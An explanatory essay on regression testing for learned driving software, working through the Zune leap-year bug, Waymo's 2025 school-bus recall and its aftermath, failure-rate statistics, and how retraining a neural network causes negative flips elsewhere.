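# Testing learned driving software: whether fixed bugs stay fixed and whether rare scenarios are covered

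## What regression testing assumes about software

An automated driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle without a human driver. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered more than 170 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). Developers keep revising the software and send each new version, or release, to the fleet. Each release raises the questions of whether faults fixed in earlier releases are still fixed, and whether the tests before the release reached the rare situations in which the software might fail for the first time.

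Regression testing is the standard method software engineers use to check whether old faults have returned. A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010) describes the purpose of the method as providing confidence that changes do not harm the software's existing behaviour. The method was developed around programs that people write line by line. Driving software now relies heavily on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and it is not obvious that the method carries over. Its assumptions are easiest to see in a small program unrelated to driving.

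### An ordinary bug and its repair

On 31 December 2008, an estimated one million of Microsoft's Zune portable music players froze, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Surviving Z2K* (2009). Microsoft traced the failure to how the clock software handled leap years, and advised owners to let the battery run flat and wait for the new year. The faulty code is only a few lines long, and Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* goes through it step by step.

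The player stored the date as a count of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1, and a loop converted that count into a year and a day of the year. As long as the count exceeded 365, the loop checked whether the current year was a leap year. In an ordinary year, it subtracted 365 and moved on to the next year. In a leap year, it subtracted 366 and moved on only if the count exceeded 366.

On the last day of 2008, the day count was 10,593 (the Princeton post gives 10,592, which is one day short). The years 1980 to 2007 account for 10,227 of those days, leaving 366 when the loop reached 2008. The loop kept running because 366 is more than 365, but in a leap year it subtracted days only if the count was more than 366, so it repeated with the same numbers until the battery died.

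To repair this bug, a programmer first reproduces the failure by setting the count to 10,593 and watching the program hang. She then changes the code and stores the failing input with the right answer, day 366 of 2008, as a regression test. After every later change, she reruns this test along with the program's existing tests. The stored answer and the older tests help catch two quick repairs that look reasonable but are wrong.

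| Date (day count) | Original code | Inner check becomes "366 or more" | Outer check becomes "more than 366" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2008 (10,593) | hangs | day 0 of 2009 (wrong) | day 366 of 2008 (right) |
| 1 Jan 2009 (10,594) | day 1 of 2009 (right) | day 1 of 2009 (right) | day 1 of 2009 (right) |
| 1 Jan 2010 (10,959) | day 1 of 2010 (right) | day 1 of 2010 (right) | day 366 of 2009 (wrong) |

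Loosening the inner check ends the hang but produces a date that does not exist, and a test that checked only whether the player starts would miss the error. Raising the limit in the outer check gives the right answer on the day of the failure and passes the new test, but it breaks every 1 January that follows an ordinary year, which the original code handled correctly. Only an older test on such a date would catch this regression. A correct repair leaves both limits unchanged and ends the loop when a leap year has exactly 366 days left.

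The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, has separate names for the two checks in its *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024). Confirmation testing establishes that the original defect is gone, and regression testing establishes that the change did no damage elsewhere, even when the fix has already passed its confirmation test. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would reveal it, a rule that has produced thousands of tests. Before adding a change to the shared code, they typically run about 305,000 test cases, which takes a few minutes. The full set of tests must pass on several platforms before each release.

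### Five things the method takes for granted

Regression testing needs a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. For the Zune, the specification is the calendar. In *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, Rothermel and Harrold (1996) define a test as an identifier, an input and the output that the specification prescribes for that input. The specification also determines which old tests are obsolete. If a company decides that its players should count days from 0, the stored output for 31 December 2008 is no longer right. Rothermel and Harrold point out that without a way to recognise obsolete tests, nobody can judge whether the remaining ones are correct.

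A specification is of little use unless something compares it with what the program did. In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour seen in a test was correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle *D* as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to the system and how the system responded, and returns true or false. *D* may be partial, returning no verdict for some records. The paper compares *D* with an imaginary oracle *G* that is always right. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (*G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*)). The check "does the player start?" is complete, since a player with the right date always starts, but it is not sound, since it also accepts day 0 of 2009.

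The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without a specification or automatic check, a person has to inspect each result, which is slow. Regression testing avoids much of this work because, as Barr and colleagues observe, it implicitly treats the previous version as an oracle for whatever that version already did correctly. This works for a pure bug fix, where the desired behaviour stays the same. When the requirements change, the old verdicts no longer apply to the affected inputs, and someone has to supply new ones.

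Results also have to be repeatable. If a count of 10,593 hung the player only some of the time, one passing run after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair worked. Rothermel and Harrold use the term "controlled regression testing" for rerunning a test on the modified program while holding constant everything except the code that might influence the output. Testers can attribute a different result to the change in the code only under this condition.

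That condition makes it possible to trace a change to its effects. Suppose the old version passed all its tests, the testers can recognise obsolete tests, and everything but the code stays constant. Rothermel and Harrold show that, under these assumptions, a test that is still valid can give a new output only if it runs new or modified code, or used to run code that the programmer has deleted. A team that edits the date loop can therefore skip every test that never reaches the loop. ISTQB recommends this kind of impact analysis before regression testing, to find which parts of the software a change could affect.

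Finally, one test has to represent many inputs, because nobody can try them all. The usual technique is equivalence partitioning, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should process in the same way. If one member of a group exposes a defect, any other member should too, so in theory one test per group is enough. How much of the whole a set of tests covers is a separate question, and a much harder one when the inputs have no limit. In the Zune's case, 31 December 2008 represents 31 December 2012, when the same loop would have hung again. Reading the code confirms this, since both dates reach the loop's last year with 366 days left. Closeness on the calendar is a poor guide to grouping, because the Zune worked normally on 30 December 2008, only one day earlier. ISTQB warns that understanding how a program will treat different values is often complicated,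 and advises care in choosing the groups.

### How driving software is put together

The classic design for a driving system divides the work among modules. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a stationary school bus 30 metres ahead with its stop arm out. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Waymo (2024) describes its system this way, with data from cameras, radar, microphones and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each module may be learned, written by hand as rules, or a mixture of the two.

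Modules exchange messages, which testers can record. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes recordings of drives that contain all the sensor data and all the messages that the modules produced. After engineers update the traffic-light detector, they can run the new version alone on the recorded camera images and look at what it detects. A team with a modular system can therefore run something close to the Zune routine on one part at a time.

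The alternative is an end-to-end network, one large learned component that turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands without an intermediate list of objects defined by engineers. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that EMMA, a Waymo research model of this type, strongly resembles the systems that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe using.

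Waymo's vehicles fall somewhere between the two designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions, and a second processes images and language to handle situations that need more interpretation. A diagram in Tsui's talk shows both feeding another component that produces the driving actions and the predictions about other road users, so prediction and planning are no longer clearly separated. A separate safety validator then checks the output. In *Waymo AI*, a set of personal notes on Waymo's post, bengravell presumes that the validator is not learned.

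### What training does

Nearly all learned components in driving software are neural networks. A neural network is a long, fixed series of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the results.

Suppose the network is to recognise stopped school buses. The training program takes an image for which the right answer is on file, runs the network on it and computes a loss *L*, a number that is larger the further the network's answer lies from the right one. For every weight *w* it then works out how *L* would change if *w* grew slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

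*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size, which the engineers choose. The program repeats this update over many images, usually in small batches, and nobody writes a rule about stop arms. Training ends when the program's answers are good enough on images it was not trained on.

This is why an engineer can't trace a trained network's wrong answer to a faulty line of code. In the Zune's code, a programmer can point to the comparison with 366. When a network misses a stop arm, the computer performs the same multiplications and additions as it does for the images the network gets right. The error comes from how the weights act together on that image, and the same weights produce correct answers on other images. Engineers can add examples, correct labels or change the loss and then retrain, but this produces a new set of weights that they still have to test.

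The code around a network can contain ordinary bugs. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found one while testing V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Their test harness, the program that runs the tests and computes the scores, was including meaningless zeros in an average. They located the fault by reading the code. Correcting it changed the results of 11 of their 506 tests, although the model's weights had not changed.

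### Where the assumptions come under strain

Learned components weaken all five assumptions. Engineers cannot completely specify what a stopped school bus looks like in pixels, which is much of the reason for training a network. In many traffic situations several manoeuvres would be acceptable, so the oracle has no single right answer to store. Results may not repeat, since some learning programs give different outputs from run to run and two rounds of training on the same data can produce different weights. Changes are hard to trace because retraining can alter every weight at once and because, as Huo and colleagues stress, changes to data, preprocessing and configuration count alongside changes to code. Two images that look the same to a person can also lead a network to different answers, so the result of one test is less reliable evidence of how the network will handle similar inputs.

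Some of the behaviour of learned driving software can be specified precisely. It therefore goes too far to classify machine learning systems as "non-testable" by traditional methods, as some researchers had done according to *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019). Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues acknowledged in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) that the formal properties of neural networks are difficult to characterise. A year later, in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), the same group wrote precise requirements for a driving system that contained neural networks, using signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities may vary over time. Such a requirement might be that whenever an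 obstacle comes within a certain distance, the vehicle must stop within so many seconds. These rules cover only part of good driving, but for that part they provide both a specification and an oracle.

Conventional software doesn't meet the five conditions as neatly as the Zune example suggests, either. Barr and colleagues note that practitioners often write no specification. Rothermel and Harrold warned in 1996 that nondeterminism, timing and interaction with the outside world make controlled testing difficult, and that a program can fail on a new computer just because the machine has less memory. Hand-written driving code has all these problems. In *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025) survey test methods for robots and vehicles that run on a common software framework, the Robot Operating System. They argue that a small code change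 in such systems can cascade through perception, planning and control, so the traditional expectation that effects stay local fails whether or not the changed part is learned.

Learned and ordinary software therefore differ largely in degree in how much they strain specifications, oracles and repeatability. The difference is more basic for tracing changes and grouping inputs, because testers of ordinary software can fall back on reading the code for both. For example, a hand-written planner might brake when the gap to the car in front drops below 20 metres. It treats 19.9 and 20.1 metres differently, which breaks the expectation that nearby inputs behave alike, but the threshold is in the source code, so a tester can put one case on each side of it. A network that has learned when to brake also has a threshold, but it may shift with the light, the road surface or the shape of the car ahead,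 and it is not recorded in any file.

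## What counts as a fix: the Waymo school-bus recall

A programmer who repairs the Zune's date loop can confirm that the day count that froze the player now gives the right date, that the loop always ends, and, because the loop is short enough to read in full, that no other date will freeze it. The word "fixed" covers all three claims. With driving software the claims are separate, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

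The scene claim is that the new release behaves correctly in the encounter that went wrong. That encounter is a single concrete scenario, meaning a traffic situation with every position, speed and condition fixed. The mechanism claim is that the sequence of events inside the system that produced the failure can no longer happen in any scenario. The rate claim is that the share of the fleet's actual encounters with a scenario class that end in failure is below a stated number. A scenario class is all the concrete scenarios that fit one description, such as "a stopped school bus with its stop arm out".

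A patch that returned day 366 of 2008 whenever the Zune's count was 10,593 would satisfy the scene claim, but the mechanism would remain and the player would hang again on 31 December 2012. Removing a mechanism doesn't guarantee a low failure rate, because other mechanisms can cause the same failure. The rate can also be low while a mechanism remains, if the conditions that trigger it are rare. Waymo's December 2025 recall of its school-bus software, number 25E084, has elements of all these cases.

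### How a waiting car came to drive on

Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The software included features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. After that, a car could slow or stop correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing, but the software could then wrongly calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

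Waymo told NHTSA that the features had existed earlier and that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. By that account it was a regression, caused by an interaction between two parts of the software. A predictor led the software to register a blockage where there was none, and the software gave clearing a blockage priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo did not explain what the wrong predictions were, or whether a learned component made them. The order of priorities apparently predated the wrong predictions. If so, the software could have failed in the same way before August, but nothing had triggered the failure, and a low failure rate in July would have given engineers no reason to look for it.

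The first event Waymo later traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring detected it, and no citation followed. In October, engineers analysing a rise in the rate of such passes found the cause. Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to send out a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, when all 3,067 affected vehicles already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions related to the behaviour.

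Meanwhile, people outside Waymo were finding the problem in other ways. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses, though none of the district's drivers had reported it.

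### What the hotfix changed

Waymo told NHTSA that it repaired the fault by changing the software's priorities. The new software no longer ranks moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo could instead have withdrawn the new prediction method, which would have removed the false blockages. But the old priorities would have remained, and a later predictor could have triggered the same fault.

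This supports the mechanism claim better than a successful rerun of the September encounter would. If the new ordering is strict, it breaks the chain whatever the predictor produces. But the ordering takes effect only if the system recognises the school bus and its active signals, including the stop arm.

The hotfix also contained other enhancements to behaviour around school buses, so if violations fell after 17 November, it would be hard to tell whether the new priorities or the other enhancements were responsible. The only thing Waymo reported about testing before the rollout was that validation had been successful.

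Austin ISD soon decided that the fix had failed. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November telling the district about its software updates, which the lawyers said were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". However, the latest of the 19 passes happened on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and Waymo was updating its cars in stages and did not finish until 17 November. Any of the five may therefore have involved a car that still ran the old release. The five passes support the complaint about speed, but counting them as failures of the hotfix would require knowing which software each car was running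 that day.

### Signs of more than one mechanism

If Waymo's cars were already passing stopped buses before mid-September, the August release cannot explain all the violations. Austin's school year began on 19 August, about four weeks earlier. The district attached a record of the violations to its November letter, but published accounts give a period instead of individual dates. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* places the 19 incidents between 19 August and 14 November, and NewsNation counts them "since the first week of school". Either phrase could describe the period the district reviewed, with the first violation coming weeks later. The district's figure of 1.5 violations a week doesn't show when they began, since it is roughly 19 divided by the number of weeks in the whole period.

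The dates from Atlanta are more suggestive. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations there "since May", three months before the August release. But May, too, may only be when the counting began. A recorded violation from May or early August would show that the violations began before the release.

Waymo's own count is stronger evidence. The company linked 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, to the behaviour in the recall. By mid-November the two school districts had recorded 25 violations, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Even if all 12 citations came from those two cities, 13 violations have no published explanation. Some may have had the same cause but been missing from Waymo's list, perhaps because nobody had finished analysing them.

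The videos also show behaviour that the recall does not obviously cover. Waymo described cars that were stopping or had stopped and then moved off too early. Some cars in the footage reviewed by KXAN, NewsNation's Austin affiliate, fit this description, but others did not stop before reaching the bus. Some drove past the first stop arm, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm. Such a late stop suggests that the system recognised the signals late or misjudged where to wait, but we cannot tell which from video taken outside the car.

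Even the Atlanta incident that led to the federal investigation is hard to attribute to a specific cause. NHTSA describes a car that came out of a side street on the right of the bus, stopped, drove around the front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and continued down its left side past the stop arm. Waymo told KXAN that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. If the car could not see the signals, a rule that gives them priority would not have stopped it. The incident happened on 22 September, the same date as the first event in the recall report, but Waymo did not state there whether they were the same event.

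### Violations after the rollout

The fleet had the new software by 17 November. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus while students were boarding. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) dates the company's 20th citation of the school year to the same day. Waymo's recall report, filed on 10 December, lists no related citation after 14 November. The company had therefore either traced the December incident to another cause or not yet identified the cause.

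More incidents followed. On 19 December, a Waymo car moved through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put Austin's total at 24 by mid-January, though Blad gave 23 later that month. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another incident on 25 March 2026.

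The best-documented case happened on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but has no enforcement powers, gave a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on an undivided Austin street with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

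The waiting Waymo car contacted remote assistance, whose staff give the vehicle information or advice from a distance. The prompt was "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

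The car stopped where it should have, then moved off after an agent gave it a wrong answer. The account doesn't involve a supposed blockage, so this failure would still have happened even if the recall's mechanism were completely gone and every encounter from September passed on a rerun. The software may have contributed, since it asked the agent about something the car's own cameras might have shown, then let the car go after a single "No". The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A repair might change what the agent sees on the screen, how agents are trained, or how much weight the car gives their answers, but none of these would change the order of priorities that Waymo repaired in November.

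The January incident therefore does not count against the recall report's claim about the mechanism, but it belongs in any count used to test the claim about the rate. NHTSA's categories were already broad enough to include it, because they covered passes regardless of cause. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, the agency asked about any passing of a school bus that was about to load or unload passengers, doing so or finishing, and any passing while a stop arm was out. It defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", and it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance.

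### How low a rate is low enough

Judging a fix by how often the cars illegally pass stopped school buses requires a target rate. State law suggests zero, since it makes no allowance for occasional passes. Waymo has preferred to compare its cars with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

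Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Blad cites a survey-based estimate from the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States. In Austin, the district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations between August and late November 2025, and 19 of them, about 0.3 per cent, went to Waymo. On 12 January, the other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. Peña may well be right, but these figures don't establish it, because Waymo also accounts for a small share of Austin's traffic. The comparison requires knowing how many times each group met a stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human passing rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report includes neither those rates nor Waymo's own.

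### How many encounters the claim needs

Take one failure in 10,000 encounters as an illustrative limit. Suppose that every encounter with a stopped bus ends in failure with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* encounters all go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, a fleet needs a clean run so long that it would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the rate were really *p*:

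(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

This is the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the fleet needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

If one failure occurs, the calculation must also include the chance of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance of at most one failure falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 4.74, so the team needs about 47,000 encounters. With five failures, *np* has to reach 10.5, which means about 105,000 encounters. The team should also choose its target beforehand. If it plans to stop at 30,000 encounters with no failures but continue to 47,000 after one, it has two chances to pass, and the risk of accepting software with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

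How long this takes depends on how often the fleet meets a stopped bus. Blad reports that Peña wrote in January 2026 that Waymo's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The weekly numbers in the table are assumptions based on that phrase. They may be too high, because Peña's figure might include moving buses.

| Assumed encounters with stopped buses per week | Weeks needed with no failures | Weeks needed with one failure | Weeks needed with five failures |
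|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 | 24 | 53 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 9.5 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 5 | 10.5 |

So a large fleet could show within a school term that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but a staged test is far too small to do so. In early December, Austin ISD lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session, School Transportation News reports. If each car had met a bus every two minutes, the session would have produced 240 encounters. Even with no failures, that would have supported only a failure rate below about 1 in 80. Such a session can check particular scenes and might reveal what causes a failure, but it provides almost no evidence about the rate. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that two or three more violations followed the session.

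The data from the weeks after the rollout do not support a rate below 1 in 10,000 either. Austin's count rose by five in the roughly eight weeks between mid-November and 12 January. At an assumed 5,000 encounters a week, the national fleet would have had 40,000 encounters in that time. Five failures in 40,000 is a rate of 1.25 in 10,000, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.6 in 10,000. Both figures favor Waymo because they divide one city's failures by the whole fleet's encounters. Atlanta's count also rose, from six in early December to nine by late January.

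The fall in Austin's violations doesn't establish whether the hotfix reduced the rate at all, because some of the fall could be due to school holidays. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week before mid-November. At that rate, eight more weeks would have brought about 12, and the chance of five or fewer would have been only 2%. But buses don't run at Thanksgiving or over the winter break. If those holidays removed three of the eight weeks, the expected number drops to 7.5 and the chance of five or fewer rises to about 24%.

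### The recall query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not concluded that the hotfix failed. The public tallies do not show the majority it cites, since Austin had recorded 19 violations by mid-November and only five more by mid-January, so the agency must be working from a different set of incidents.

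Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This deserves to be taken seriously. About 32 weeks passed between the 25 March incident and the opening of the query, or perhaps 20 excluding the summer holidays. Assuming 5,000 encounters a week, those 20 weeks would include 100,000 encounters. If none of them ended in failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3 in 10,000, well below the illustrative limit.

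Citation counts can miss failures, because a failure leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it and someone follows it up. The first event in Waymo's chronology led to no citation, and Austin ISD learned of its violations only by reviewing its footage. All of Austin's buses have cameras, but Waymo drives in many other districts. The Los Angeles district told Education Week that it had no documented violations, and several others did not reply. If cameras recorded only one encounter in ten, only 10,000 of the 100,000 encounters would have been observed, and the limit would rise to 3 in 10,000.

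A smaller problem is that the clean period begins just after a known failure, which biases the count in the software's favour. The period also probably spans several releases, so it does not measure any one of them. Encounters are not fully independent when the same cars meet the same buses at the same stops every morning, so 100,000 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent encounters.

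In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the information that would resolve these doubts. It requested the software version in each incident, the failure mechanisms, every related change to the system since March 2020, and the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to respond, according to FOX 7 Austin. The encounter counts do not appear to be public. With those counts and Waymo's own record of every pass, cited or not, an outsider could replace the assumed 5,000 encounters a week with a measured number and calculate the rate of passes per encounter for each software release.

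## Why retraining one component changes behaviour elsewhere

In Waymo's school-bus recall, a change to prediction altered how the cars behaved while waiting at a bus. Engineers can often trace a side effect like this through hand-written code. But in a neural network, every output depends on the same weights, so retraining it to recognise school buses better also changes, at least slightly, its outputs for fire engines, roadworks and empty streets. If other components use those outputs, the change spreads to them too.

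### How a training step on one scene affects another

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for a scene *x*, say a score that should be high when the car has to stop. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the output changes as that weight grows. Suppose the training program takes a single step on a scene *x*₀, and let *d* be the rate at which the loss on *x*₀ changes with the output there. If the output is too low, *d* is negative. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is *d* times ∇*f*(*x*₀), so a step of size *η* changes the weights by

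Δ*w* = −*η* *d* ∇*f*(*x*₀)

The new weights apply to every scene. If the change is small, the output on another scene *x* moves by approximately ∇*f*(*x*) · Δ*w*. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Substituting for Δ*w* gives

Δ*f*(*x*) ≈ −*η* *d* ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*₀)

A toy network with two weights shows the effect. Its output is *w*₁ times "red lights flashing" plus *w*₂ times "large yellow body", where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The car stops if the output exceeds 0.5. The weights start at *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 0.3. A stopped school bus has both features, so the output is 0.4 and the car wrongly drives on.

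The training program now takes one step on the bus, with a target output of 1, a loss of ½(*f* − 1)² and a step size of 0.5. Here *d* is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the gradient is the list of features, (1, 1). Both weights rise by 0.3, to 0.4 and 0.6, and the output for the bus becomes 1. A parked yellow lorry, with features (0, 1), has an inner product of 1 with the bus, so the formula predicts that its output will rise by 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3. It does, from 0.3 to 0.6, and the car now stops behind a parked lorry that it used to drive around. A grey car with neither feature has an inner product of 0 with the bus, so its output does not change.

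A training step on one scene shifts the output on another in the same direction if the inner product is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Whether the shift helps depends on the right answer for the second scene, so the shift would have helped if the yellow vehicle had been another school bus.

*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) measured this on real networks. It used losses instead of outputs, so a positive inner product always means that a small step on one example also reduces the loss on the other. In a network that classified pictures of clothing, a step on one picture helped only pictures of the same class at first, but helped other classes too as training went on. In a network trained on 100 categories of small photographs, steps helped related categories more than unrelated ones, although the network had no information about which categories were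 related. In the same way, a repair for one bus can improve behaviour on other buses, but it can also change behaviour on yellow lorries.

The size of the push also depends on the training example. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the influence of one example on another into their similarity, a normalisation factor from converting scores into probabilities, and the gap between the network's answer on the training example and the right one (*d* in the formula above). Other things being equal, training on a scene the network got badly wrong therefore changes its answers on other scenes more than training on one it nearly got right, and engineers specifically collect badly wrong scenes for retraining.

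### Where the approximation fails

The formula is exact for the toy network because its output is a weighted sum. For a real network it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size. The table of these inner products for all pairs of training examples is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the gradients depend on the current weights, so the table changes slightly after every step. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), it stays almost constant only in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small step sizes. Fort and colleagues saw large changes in practice. Once their networks began to overfit, or fit details peculiar to the training pictures, a step on one picture no longer consistently improved results on others, even in the same class.

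An engineer who briefly adjusts an existing network can use the inner products to choose which scenes to recheck. Full retraining takes many thousands of steps, often from new random weights, so the new network is more than a small step from the old one and the formula cannot predict how they will differ.

A changed output doesn't always change the decision, either. The lorry's output rose by 0.3 and crossed the threshold of 0.5, but the same rise from 0.1 would have left it below the threshold. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes the same effect in image classifiers. When the margin between the right class and the next most likely one is small, a slight shift in the boundary can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

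### Counting what an update breaks

The direct way to find out what a retraining has broken is to run the old and new models on the same labelled scenes. Researchers call a regression on a single input a negative flip. A positive flip is the reverse, an input that only the new model gets right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all *N* test cases that are negative flips:

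NFR = (1/*N*) × (number of cases with the old answer right and the new answer wrong)

Suppose a team tests both models on 100,000 scenes and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 93,500 | 1,500 | 95,000 |
| Old model wrong | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 96,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

The net gain of 1,000 scenes comes from 2,500 positive flips and 1,500 negative ones, so the negative flip rate is 1.5%. This rate can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, which are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 4,000 negative flips, because the new model gets at most 4,000 scenes wrong.

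Yan and colleagues also compare the negative flip rate with the rate expected if the two models made their errors independently. In that case, the new model would get 4% of the old model's 95,000 correct scenes wrong, or 3,800. The 1,500 actual flips are about 39% of that number, and this ratio is called the relative negative flip rate. It is useful for comparing updates with different accuracies, because a model that makes few errors can't have many negative flips.

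A driving team also needs to know which scenes flipped. If 300 of the 100,000 scenes show a stopped school bus, the new model could fail all 300 while overall accuracy still rose to 96%. The team would notice only if it counted flips separately for each scenario class. Counting flips also requires an oracle for every scene, and whole driving manoeuvres often lack one.

Negative flips are common even when a new model is a large improvement. Yan and colleagues compared AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. About 3% of the test images were negative flips, which AlexNet classified correctly and ResNet-152 did not. The researchers also compared two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of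 those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy.

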